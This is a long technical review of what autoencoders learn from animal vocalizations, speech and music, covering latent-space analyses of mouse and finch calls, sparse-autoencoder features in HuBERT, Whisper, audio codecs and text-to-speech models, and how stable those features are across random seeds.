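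Goffinet, Brudner and colleagues (2021), in *Low-dimensional learned feature spaces quantify individual and group differences in vocal repertoires*, tried this on laboratory mice and zebra finches. Male mice that meet a female, or smell her urine, produce rapid series of calls at 30 to 110 kilohertz, above the range of human hearing. Male finches sing a short, fixed song learned from an older male.

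### What the VAEs received and what they kept

Each input was a 128-by-128-pixel spectrogram of one syllable, a stretch of sound with silence on either side. The encoder reduced these 16,384 pixel values to 32 latent dimensions. After training, only five to seven directions in the latent space each accounted for at least 1 per cent of the variance. *Rates of ultrasonic vocalizations are more strongly related than acoustic features* (2022) used the same software and found four dimensions for the calls of mouse pups.

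These figures measure the size of the latent subspace in use, not the number of named factors. Goffinet and colleagues found single latent dimensions harder to interpret than measurements such as average frequency. Their VAE's latent space may also have been less tied to particular axes than a standard VAE's, because they let the encoder's noise correlate across dimensions, along one direction per input.

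Each syllable's hand-chosen measurements were predicted from its latent vector by averaging the measurements of the ten syllables with the nearest latent vectors, and its latent vector was predicted from the measurements in the same way. The latent vectors explained 64 to 95 per cent of the variance in the hand-chosen measurements, depending on the measurement. The measurements explained less of the variance in the latent vectors, so the VAE apparently encoded most of what the software measured, along with additional information.

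The size of that surplus is uncertain. Many of the hand-chosen measurements are strongly correlated, so a distance computed from them counts the same property several times, which can produce poor nearest neighbours even when the measurements contain the relevant information. Goffinet and colleagues also report that the latent vectors spread their variance over more independent directions, but the VAE's prior pushes the dimensions it uses towards equal variance and low correlation regardless of the data.

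Better evidence comes from facts about the animals that the VAE never received. Biologists already knew that a male finch sings more uniformly to a female than when he sings alone. The standard birdsong software showed a reduction in variability of 0 to 20 per cent, depending on the syllable, while the latent vectors showed 27 to 37 per cent. The latent vectors also better predicted the social context and the strain and identity of a mouse. Goffinet and colleagues also plotted the songs of ten adult finches and of the ten older males that had tutored them. The pupil's song lay along the tutor's in nine of the ten pairs, although there are about 3.6 million ways to match pupils with tutors.

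So some of the additional information is about the animals and not just about the recordings. None of these tests identifies what it is.

### Separate syllables in finches, a continuum in mice

The latent vectors of one male finch formed six clear groups, one for each syllable of his song. The latent vectors of one male mouse formed a single group, although many researchers sort mouse calls into types. Two-dimensional plots can hide real clusters or show false ones, so Goffinet and colleagues ran further tests in the full latent space.

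They fitted clusters to the vocalizations of both species and scored how compact and well separated the clusters were, then did the same for Gaussian noise with the same covariance. Both species scored higher than the noise, but the mouse score was closer to the noise score than to the finch score. When they fitted clusters separately to different parts of the data, the finch syllables received nearly the same labels each time, while the mouse labels were much less consistent with more than two clusters. They could also connect very different mouse calls, but not finch syllables, through a chain of real calls in which each resembled the next.

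The contrast between the species is partly due to how the researchers prepared the recordings. They kept only the parts of the finch recordings that matched a template of the bird's song, then removed eight clusters of wrongly cut syllables, leaving the six clear ones. Few people doubt that finches sing distinct syllables, but this preparation made the finch data tidier than the mouse data before the two were compared.

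In *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires*, Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner (2020) saw the same contrast without an autoencoder. They applied UMAP directly to spectrograms and found that songbird calls were more clustered than mammal calls, with mouse calls in a single cluster. But they measured clustering after reducing the data to two dimensions, and they warn that the recordings came from very different settings.

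### The case for discrete mouse calls

Good evidence supports the belief in distinct types. Holy and Guo (2005), in *Ultrasonic Songs of Male Mice*, followed the pitch of each call in steps of about a millisecond. The pitch usually changed gradually, but sometimes it jumped by tens of kilohertz. They plotted the pitch at each moment against the pitch at the next for more than 15,000 syllables from 45 mice, and the jumps fell into three separate groups. They then measured the differences between whole pitch curves and found clusters that corresponded to particular sequences of jumps.

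Holy and Guo found no other basis for sorting the calls, and described considerable continuous variation within each type. Later schemes divided calls more finely, and *Unusual Repertoire of Vocalizations in the BTBR T+tf/J Mouse Model of Autism* (2008) sorts pup calls into ten categories. *Automated classification of mouse pup isolation syllables* (2013) shows the weakness of such schemes. Among calls without a jump, the change in frequency varied continuously, and an arbitrary cutoff of 6 kilohertz separated "flat" calls from "rising" ones.

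Different sorting programs also group the same calls differently. Hertz, Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal structure of mouse courtship vocalizations facilitates syllable labeling*, adapted three programs so that each sorted the same 346,632 calls into eight types. Calls that one program gave the same label were spread across most of another program's labels. The groupings overlapped more than expected by chance, but renaming the types could not make them match.

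The findings of 2005 and 2021 may conflict less than they seem to. The labels for mouse calls stayed fairly consistent when the calls were sorted into two clusters, which is compatible with a broad division between calls with and without large jumps, each group containing a continuum. The two studies also measured the difference between calls in different ways. In a pitch curve, a jump of 30 kilohertz counts six times as much as one of 5. In a spectrogram, a call is a thin line on an empty background, and once two lines no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not increase the pixel difference. A VAE trained on pixel error may therefore give the jumps little weight. Running both analyses on the same recordings would test this explanation and remove any effect of the different mouse strains.

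Recording conditions may also matter. Hertz and colleagues recorded males together with females and found that call durations followed a smooth curve with no sign of separate groups. *Courtship behaviour reveals temporal regularity is a critical social cue* (2023), which recorded solitary males responding to urine, reports two peaks in call duration, at 23 and 88 milliseconds.

### What would settle the question

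More clustering tests on sound alone cannot settle whether mice have call types. When Sainburg and colleagues applied their method to human consonants, the sounds mostly occupied different regions but blended smoothly into one another, even though human listeners hear them as separate categories. Goffinet and colleagues raise the same caveat about their own result, citing swamp sparrows, whose brains and behaviour respond categorically to gradual changes in syllable duration.

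Hertz and colleagues proposed judging a set of labels by how well they predict the next call in a sequence. When calls in their data were labelled only by whether they contained a jump, knowing the previous call's label reduced the uncertainty about the next from 0.98 to 0.93 bits. This is a sensible way to choose between labelling schemes, but it can't show that distinct call types exist, because continuous properties are also correlated between neighbouring calls. Call durations, for example, had a correlation of 0.44. If a Gaussian quantity with that correlation is split at its median into "high" and "low", the next label matches the previous one about 65 per cent of the time and the uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.94 bits, so arbitrary labels on a continuum would do about as well as the jump labels did.

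A more direct approach is to test which calls mice can tell apart. Neilans, Holfoth and colleagues (2014), in *Discrimination of Ultrasonic Vocalizations by CBA/CaJ Mice*, trained five mice to report when a repeated call changed to a different one. The main dimension in the pattern of their errors separated calls with jumps from simple upward sweeps, though the calls with jumps also had harmonics. Screven and Dent (2019), in *Perception of Ultrasonic Vocalizations by Socially Housed and Isolated Mice*, used 18 calls from three human-defined categories and concluded that mice may perceive at least two of them as categories. But calls from different categories also tend to differ more acoustically, and the mice were generally better at telling apart dissimilar calls.

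A stricter experiment would use a series of artificial calls that changes from one supposed type to another in equal acoustic steps. If mice perceive types, they should notice a step across the boundary more easily than a step within either type. A VAE's decoder could produce such a series, and researchers have already used VAEs to make intermediate birdsong syllables for playback experiments. But equal steps in the latent space may not produce equal changes in the sound, so the steps would have to be matched acoustically.

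Evidence about how mice produce the calls would also help. *The breath shape controls intonation of mouse vocalizations* (2024) links a call's pitch pattern to the breath that carries it. Airflow varies continuously, but the calls could still fall into discrete types, since a gradual change in airflow can make the pitch jump suddenly in the mechanical whistles that Holy and Guo discuss.

Researchers still routinely sort calls into discrete types. *Transcriptomics and functional genomics implicate WNT3 in hemispheric lateralization of speech production* (2026) sorts 813 mouse calls into ten types with k-means, which produces clusters even when the data vary continuously. *Npas4 regulates synaptic development in the patch/striosome compartment and early affective vocalization* (2026) analyses the transitions between call types. Using a VAE doesn't remove the choice of how to divide the calls.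 *Unsupervised discovery of family specific vocal usage in the Mongolian gerbil* (2024) divides the latent vectors into 70 clusters, a number the researchers chose partly from what they already knew about gerbil calls.

Other methods do not sort calls into strictly separate types. *Graded calls of the smallest terrestrial mammal, the Etruscan shrew* (2024) lets a call belong partly to several clusters. The software package *chatter* (2025) trains a VAE and then uses the latent vectors to measure how predictable a sequence is, without assigning types.

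### Speech measurements applied to bats and mosquitoes

When researchers have no list of factors for a species, they can borrow one from speech. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear probes could recover 88 acoustic measurements, designed for speech, from six large audio models. Only one of the models, BirdMAE, is a kind of autoencoder, trained to rebuild hidden parts of a spectrogram. The 34,054 recordings came from dogs, bats, birds, marine mammals, mosquitoes and people.

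The probes recovered loudness best, with an R² of 0.76, and f0 worst, with 0.33. The low f0 score could reflect a serious gap in the representation, since f0 measurements were among the most useful for telling bird species and individual dogs apart. It could also reflect measurement error. Nolasco and colleagues point out that the software may have measured f0 badly in animal recordings, which would give even a perfect representation of pitch a low score. Repeating the test on calls with hand-checked f0 would separate these explanations.

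Some of the 88 measurements may also be meaningless for some of the animals. The list includes formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract, but a mosquito's whine comes from its wings. If a probe fails to recover a mosquito's "first formant", we learn nothing about whether the model represents mosquitoes well.

### Pitch, loudness and brightness in music

Music has more theory behind it than mouse calls do. Pitch has a standard scale and loudness has a standard physical measure, but timbre has no agreed set of dimensions. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute when both play the same note equally loudly.

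Many music generators include an autoencoder. They first produce a series of latent vectors, then decode them into sound. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) examined the latent spaces of the song generator DiffRhythm's VAE and of the codecs EnCodec and WavTokenizer. They trained sparse autoencoders, which have many latent dimensions but activate only a few at a time, to reconstruct the latent vectors. They then used linear probes to predict three properties of the sound from the sparse features. The data were about 31 hours of chorales, pop singing, drums, guitar and piano.

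| Property | Classes | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 0.56–0.63 |
| Loudness, the other two | 20 | 0.17–0.49 |
| Spectral centroid | 20 | 0.17–0.46 |

The pitch result is strong, since guessing among 66 equally common classes would be right 1.5 per cent of the time. What the probe learned to predict is less clear, because the pitch labels came from CREPE, a program that estimates one pitch at a time, but the chorales have four voices and drums often have no definite pitch. For loudness and the centroid, Paek and colleagues divided the range into classes of equal width, so a few classes may contain most of the data, and always guessing the most common class could score well above 5 per cent. They also give no scores for the same probes on the original latent vectors, so the figures show that the information is linearly available, but not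 that the sparse autoencoder made it so.

They tested the decoder by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the sparse features and turning the result back into sound. In the chorale they show, pitch, loudness and brightness each moved towards the target while the other properties stayed largely the same. They did not report measurements of the side effects, which in speech VAEs were sometimes almost as large as the intended change.

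The probes also tracked DiffRhythm as it generated music in 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by the centroid and then loudness. The order is uncertain because the loudness probe for this latent space was wrong more than half the time.

### Why the spectral centroid is not timbre

The spectral centroid is the average frequency of a sound, weighted by the amplitude a(f) at each frequency f:

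C = Σ f · a(f) / Σ a(f).

Sounds with a higher centroid tend to seem brighter. Paek and colleagues call the centroid a "simplified proxy" for timbre, and two notes with the same pitch and centroid can still sound different. A 200-hertz note with five equally strong harmonics, at 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 hertz, has a centroid of 600 hertz. Removing the harmonics at 400 and 800 hertz leaves the pitch and centroid unchanged but makes the note sound hollow, somewhat like the low notes of a clarinet, in which the even-numbered harmonics are weak.

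The centroid of a whole note also does not depend on the order of events. A piano note played backwards has the same average spectrum as the original, but it swells and then stops abruptly, and few listeners would recognise a piano. The centroid changes with pitch, too. If a note moves up an octave and its harmonics keep their relative strengths, the centroid doubles, although a musician would say the instrument is the same.

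An accuracy of 0.17 to 0.46 is therefore weak evidence about timbre in either direction. The decoders can reproduce recognisable instruments, so the latent vectors must contain much of what distinguishes them. A higher score would have shown that brightness was easy to read from the vectors, but not how the model represents the hollowness of a clarinet or the attack of a piano.

### A missing factor or a new one

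A phonetician can call it a failure when a speech VAE has no direction for F1, because F1 is known to matter. When a VAE trained on mouse calls has a direction that matches none of the usual measurements, there are at least three possible explanations. The direction may reflect a property of the calls that nobody had thought to measure, or it may come from the recording. It may also be a mixture of familiar properties, because the data alone do not determine the latent axes.

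Goffinet and colleagues found that their software had mistaken some noises for mouse calls, and that these noises formed their own cluster in the latent space. Removing this cluster reduced one set from 17,400 syllables to 15,712. Such errors are easy to recognise in the spectrograms. It would be harder to spot a gradual effect, such as the change in a call's apparent loudness as the mouse moves its head relative to the microphone.

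Methods for naming features tend to find what people already have words for. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, report features for laughter and environmental noises, which any listener can identify. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. For animal calls, researchers would have to establish that concept before they could call a feature interpretable, and an unexplained feature can at most suggest where to look.

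A latent direction is less likely to be an accident of the model if it is related to information from outside the recordings, for example if it changes with the listener's sex or predicts what the animal does next. However, a direction that distinguishes individual mice could reflect their cages or the day of recording. Playing back calls that differ only along one latent direction, and observing whether the animals react to the difference, would be stronger evidence.

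Biologists could also use the method that located pitch and formants in a speech VAE, which was to encode synthetic sounds that varied one property at a time. Neilans and colleagues have already made such sounds for mice by resynthesising calls with the frequency raised or lowered by 10 or 20 per cent, the duration halved or doubled, or the frequency sweep removed. Encoding a series of these calls that varied in smaller steps would show which latent subspaces respond to the known properties. Any variation in natural calls that lay outside those subspaces and did not come from the recording conditions would be the best candidate for a new factor.

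## Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of speech models

Paek and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the latent vectors of music generators. Other researchers have trained them on the activations of large speech models, which are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a recording. These researchers want to find the concepts that the speech model has extracted from the sound, which may not be the factors that produced it.

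### A wide latent vector with few active dimensions

At each layer, the base version of HuBERT represents every 20 milliseconds of sound as a vector of 768 activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct these vectors. Its latent vector often has eight times as many dimensions as its input, so the SAE is constrained by a limit on how many latent dimensions can be active (nonzero) at once, rather than by a narrow bottleneck.

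Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the common TopK version. Its encoder and decoder are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b), k),

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is the activation vector, W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². If d_j is column j of W_dec, the decoder's output is

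x̂ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j,

a sum of at most k directions, each multiplied by its latent value. Researchers call a latent dimension together with its direction a feature. A variant called BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features, so that some inputs can use more than others. Older sparse autoencoders have no fixed number and instead add the sum of the latent values to the loss (an L1 penalty), which pushes most of them to zero.

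The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect each latent dimension of a sparse autoencoder to match one concept. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using a different direction for each concept and letting the directions overlap. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts, but the concepts interfere little with one another as long as few are present at once. A sparse autoencoder has enough latent dimensions to represent each concept with a separate one.

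Sparsity also favours some axes over others. Suppose laughter and applause each have their own direction and rarely occur together. Laughter alone then activates one dimension if the axes follow those directions, but two if the axes are rotated. The rotated axes are therefore a worse fit for a sparsity constraint, as they are for SlowVAE's prior when only one factor changes between frames.

However, the same limit on active dimensions can favour merging concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coloured shapes. Six latent dimensions can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine dimensions, the network can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own dimension and activate only one. Similarly, 40 phonemes and 100 speakers would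 need 140 latent dimensions with two active, or 4,000 with one active. An autoencoder with 6,000 dimensions has room for the second solution, in which no dimension stands for a phoneme or a speaker alone.

### How many features recur in HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which 50 were active per frame on average.

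To test whether the features depend on chance, they trained a second autoencoder on HuBERT's activations with a different random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if it and some feature in the second autoencoder were both active on more than half of the frames where at least one of them was active. For example, two features that are each active on 100 frames must share at least 67. The table gives the percentage of features that recurred.

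| HuBERT layer | Speech | Environmental sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 29 | 23 | 25 |
| 7 | 48 | 37 | 41 |
| 10 | 70 | 44 | 55 |
| 12 | 51 | 30 | 37 |

More than half of the features recur between seeds for speech in layers 10 and 12 and for music in layer 10, but not in the earlier layers. Aparin and colleagues summarise these results as more than half of the features recurring. They report no comparison between seeds for Whisper.

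Few features appeared in both speech models. In the final layer, only 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features (3 per cent) had a counterpart in Whisper, even though both autoencoders had learned from the same recordings. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training, since HuBERT learned to predict hidden stretches of audio while Whisper learned from transcripts. Many of the features therefore reflect how one network processes speech rather than a factor of speech in general.

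### Phonemes and the cost of erasing a vowel

Some features respond more to certain classes of speech sound. Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the last layer of a larger HuBERT, using the TIMIT sentences. For each class of speech sound, Parra averaged the activity of each of the ten features with the highest variance. Four of them responded most to affricates, such as the "ch" in "chip", while three others were active for every class. Parra concludes that the features only partly separate concepts, but does not report a score for how well they match phonemes. This version of HuBERT had also been trained further on transcripts, which may have made its activations more phonetic.

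To measure how well features matched phonemes, Aparin and colleagues gave a feature a phoneme's name if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. On new recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the name of the right phoneme. Accuracy was 92 per cent for Whisper and 89 per cent for HuBERT. This criterion is lenient, because about 50 features are active at once and their names may differ. If ten active features had the names of ten different phonemes, picked at random from 40, one of the names would be right a quarter of the time.

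One study tested how many features represent a vowel, using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. The researchers ranked HuBERT's features by how well each distinguished the letter "A", removed them in that order, and trained a new classifier after each removal. The classifiers could still recognise "A" until about 1,150 features, 19 per cent of the total, had been removed, and they recognised the other vowels well until more than 27 per cent had been removed.

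The gap between the two figures shows some separation between vowels, but removing another 8 per cent of the features was enough to damage the others too. The number of features that must be removed to erase a vowel is also uncertain. When the classifier included a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough. Aparin and colleagues put more trust in the larger figure, obtained without the penalty, because the penalty may stop a classifier from using information that is still there. But the classifier without the penalty had more features than training examples, and its training was unstable.

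Recognising a vowel took far fewer features than erasing it. The best one or two features were enough to tell a vowel from the others with high accuracy. The same was true of single dimensions of HuBERT's original activations, so this result is not due to the sparse autoencoder. A good detector for a vowel is therefore easy to find, but many other features also carry information about that vowel, so completeness, as measured by the DCI scores, is low.

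Other concepts were spread across even more features. Erasing a speaker's accent required removing about 2,000 features. Aparin and colleagues compare this with text models, in which removing a few dozen features can erase an abstract concept such as gender or occupation.

### Steering Whisper away from false speech

Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain no speech. With each transcript, it also computes the probability that the recording contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection when this probability was below 0.5 for a recording without speech, and tried to prevent these errors by changing the latent vector.

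They first trained a classifier to predict false detections from the features, which gave each feature j a weight β_j. They then selected the 100 features with the largest weights, positive or negative, and shifted each against the sign of its weight:

z_new,j = z_j − α · sign(β_j).

The decoder turned the changed latent vector back into activations, which replaced the originals in Whisper. The table gives the false detection rate on three collections of noise and other sounds, and the word error rate on ordinary speech. The third row shows a simpler method that uses no sparse autoencoder and instead shifts Whisper's activations along the difference between the average activations for false and correct detections.

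| Method | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 5.2% |
| Sparse features, α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 5.5% |
| Difference of averages | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 5.3% |
| Sparse features, α = 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 98.4% |

At the moderate strength, the false detection rate fell by 70 per cent on average, from 0.37 to 0.11, with a small increase in word errors. Steering with the sparse features also worked better than steering with the difference of averages. At the higher strength, Whisper could no longer recognise speech. Some of the improvement on WHAM may not come from steering, because in another comparison, passing the activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature lowered the rate there from 0.51 to 0.36.

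The test shows that the decoder's directions affect Whisper's behaviour. Shifting only the highest-ranked feature had little effect, so the test doesn't show that one feature represents false speech. The 100 features together define a single direction in Whisper's activations, so false speech corresponds more closely to a subspace of the autoencoder's latent space than to one latent dimension.

### Accent, age and gender in codecs

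Neural codecs are a harder case for sparse autoencoders because their activations must retain everything needed to rebuild the sound. Aparin and colleagues dropped the codec EnCodec from their study when its sparse autoencoder used only about as many features as the codec has dimensions.

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how four codecs represent accent. They averaged each recording's codec vectors over time, trained TopK autoencoders on the averages, and trained classifiers on the latent vectors to distinguish American from British speakers. They compared the F1 score with that of a classifier using the original codec vectors. They also split the latent vector into a record of which features are active and a list of the k active values, sorted from largest to smallest, with no record of which feature each value belongs to.

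The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, when the latent vector had ten times as many dimensions as the codec vector and k was 5 per cent of the codec's dimensions.

| Codec | Original F1 | Full latent vector | Which features | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 80.2 | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 79.7 | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

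Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, which were trained to imitate predictive speech models, represent accent mainly by which features are active. EnCodec and DAC, which were trained only to reconstruct audio, generally represent it more by how strongly features are active.

The DAC result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each dimension represents one concept. If each feature represented a separate concept, sorting the values and discarding their features' identities should remove most of the information about accent, but the sorted values predicted accent almost as well as the full latent vector. The values may reflect a general property of the recording. The speech came from 11 collections, so if American and British speakers tended to come from different ones, a classifier could score partly by detecting differences in microphones or rooms.

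Wang and colleagues call the change in F1 a measure of interpretability, and count smaller losses as more interpretable. But it measures how much information about accent survives in a sparse latent vector, not whether a person could understand any of the vector's dimensions. EnCodec was also at a disadvantage because its vectors have 128 dimensions, which limited its autoencoder to seven active features at a time, compared with 52 for DAC. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of EnCodec that transmits a quarter as much data also had seven active features and lost only 7 to 10 points.

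In a September 2026 follow-up, also titled *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues changed the features and measured the resulting speech. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they selected the 30 features more often active for one group and the 30 more often active for the other. Wherever these features were active in a recording, they set the source group's features to −α and the target group's to α.

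Changing the selected features altered gender most reliably. In all five codecs, a separate classifier then labeled women's voices as male, and in three of the five it also labeled men's voices as female with near certainty. Older speakers sounded younger in every codec, but making young speakers sound older worked inconsistently. Changing 60 random features of Mimi had much less effect on gender than changing the selected ones.

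Steering also generally increased word errors and lowered the estimated sound quality. A larger α did not always produce a larger change. Wang and colleagues conclude that the selected features don't fully isolate a speaker's traits from the rest of the speech. Much of the change in gender appeared at α = 0, when the method only switches the selected features off, so removing these features can alter the voice.

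### Naming the features of a text-to-speech model

Researchers have to find out what each of thousands of features represents before they can use them. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, automated this step for CosyVoice3, which reads a text and then generates speech as a sequence of 25 tokens per second. Text and speech pass through the same network, so a feature can respond to either.

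The 16,384 features were sorted by where each was most active. In layer 20, 74 per cent responded mainly to speech, 4 per cent to both text and speech, and the rest mainly to text. Gemini, an AI model, wrote a one-sentence label for a feature based on its five strongest examples. It then rated how well the label fitted other examples, some from the same feature and some from different ones.

The score, AUROC, is the probability that a true example gets a higher rating than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for speech features and 0.558 for mixed ones. The speech features may be less coherent, or Gemini may be bad at describing one-second clips. In the work on Whisper and HuBERT, an automatic captioning model described a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking", which is some evidence for the second explanation. Because Gemini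 both wrote and scored the labels, its mistakes could also have raised the scores.

Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and named the features by summarising automatic captions of typical clips. Human experts rated 50 names at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names that the same procedure gave to the model's original neurons. However, Faisal and colleagues named only the 5,000 most coherent features from a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many dimensions as the original activations, so the ratings apply to the best features rather than typical ones.

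Koriagin and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that one feature can control one property of speech. Increasing the feature labelled as laughter raised the probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791, according to a separate classifier. Changing another feature in one direction raised the probability that the voice was male from 0.63 to 0.94, and changing it in the other direction lowered the probability to 0.06. A third feature could lengthen the speaking time of the same texts from 4.0 seconds to 10.6 or shorten it to 2.8. They report that the words stayed the same.

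These changes were 50 or 60 times each feature's usual scale of activity, so, like the extreme values in Beguš's experiments, they provide less evidence about a feature's role in ordinary speech. The result also doesn't show that only one feature corresponds to laughter.

### Different seeds, different features

Researchers have studied seed dependence more thoroughly in language models than in speech models. Text has no agreed list of factors comparable to pitch, formants and phonemes, so it is harder to judge features by the factors they match. Researchers don't need such a list to check whether the same features appear in every training run.

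Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The share was 42 per cent of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

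These figures aren't comparable with those for HuBERT, because Aparin and colleagues compared when features were active rather than the features' directions. Within the language models, larger dictionaries (sets of features) had less overlap, while longer training increased it. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

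Some of the features that didn't recur were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Any single training run will therefore miss some features that people could understand.

An ideal set of features would also be complete, with no concept missing, and atomic, with no feature that can be divided further. Leask and colleagues tested for both properties. To test completeness, they added features from a larger autoencoder for GPT-2 to a smaller one. Features that resembled an existing one mostly made the reconstruction worse, because the autoencoder then represented the same information twice. Features with no close counterpart, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve it, so the smaller autoencoder was incomplete.

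To test whether features can be divided, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more general components. The components of a feature for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital "E". Given descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. The components accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

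Larger autoencoders also split features. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that became three features in a larger autoencoder, including one for letters and one for digits. The number of features therefore partly determines which concepts a researcher finds. A larger autoencoder might split a single feature for "s" by neighbouring vowel or by speaker, much as a VQ-VAE with a large codebook uses many codes for one phoneme.

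### Unstable features in shared subspaces

If a feature does not recur in a second autoencoder, it may have been an accident, or the second autoencoder may have described the same part of the activations with different axes. To investigate this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a feature with a similar direction.

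About 52 per cent of features were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. Removing the stable features made the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable features had only a small effect. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

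The unstable features of different runs nevertheless occupied similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions among one run's unstable features and used them to describe another run's unstable features. This was nearly as accurate as using the second run's own main directions.

They explain this with an artificial example in 32 dimensions. It has 100 true features, of which 80 point in unrelated directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features. Sparse autoencoders recovered the 80 separate features almost perfectly in every run. For the other 20, they found the right plane but different directions within it, and those directions recurred only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in one plane are so similar that many other sets of directions can rebuild the data about as well, which is the same rotation problem confined to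 one part of the latent space.

The real subspaces are much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features of GPT-2 fill 59 to 65 per cent of its 768 activation dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap considerably, so some of the agreement between runs is expected by chance. They also caution that their example shows how instability can arise but does not establish that every unstable feature arises this way.

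### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can have similar directions but be active at different times. Removing one would then affect the network differently from removing the other. In November 2026, Li tested for this in two image-recognition networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP (*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*).

Li removed a feature from one autoencoder's description of the activations, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change δ in its output. Removing the matched feature in an autoencoder with another seed gave a second change, δ′. The pair passed if

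Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

with both sums taken over the same 500 images. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

Li tested 2,560 pairs of matched features in each of three settings. The pass rate was 12 per cent in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 per cent in a late layer of SigLIP and 70 per cent in a late layer of DINOv2 with half as many features. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions. Matched features therefore do the same thing more often than chance, but how often varies greatly with the layer and the number of features.

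Only close matches, with cosine similarities above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder weights, passed. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of 512 close matches failed. A feature's direction alone is therefore not enough to predict its effect.

Li's results also limit what one can conclude from shared subspaces. If the second autoencoder had only represented a feature without a close match along different axes, some combination of its features should have been able to replace that feature. Li fitted the best weighted combination of all of them, but it passed as a replacement in at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs in each setting. A likely reason is that a weighted combination can reproduce a feature's direction without reproducing when the feature was active. Li tested image networks, and GPT-2 or a speech model may behave differently.

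### What sparsity leaves open

Sparsity constrains the latent axes more than a Gaussian prior does. When a latent space can rotate freely, nothing makes the same directions recur from run to run, yet half of the features that sparse autoencoders found in GPT-2 recurred almost every time. The method alone doesn't explain this, because the stable share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same autoencoders to a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labelling did not reveal the difference, since features of the random network could still get labels with high scores.

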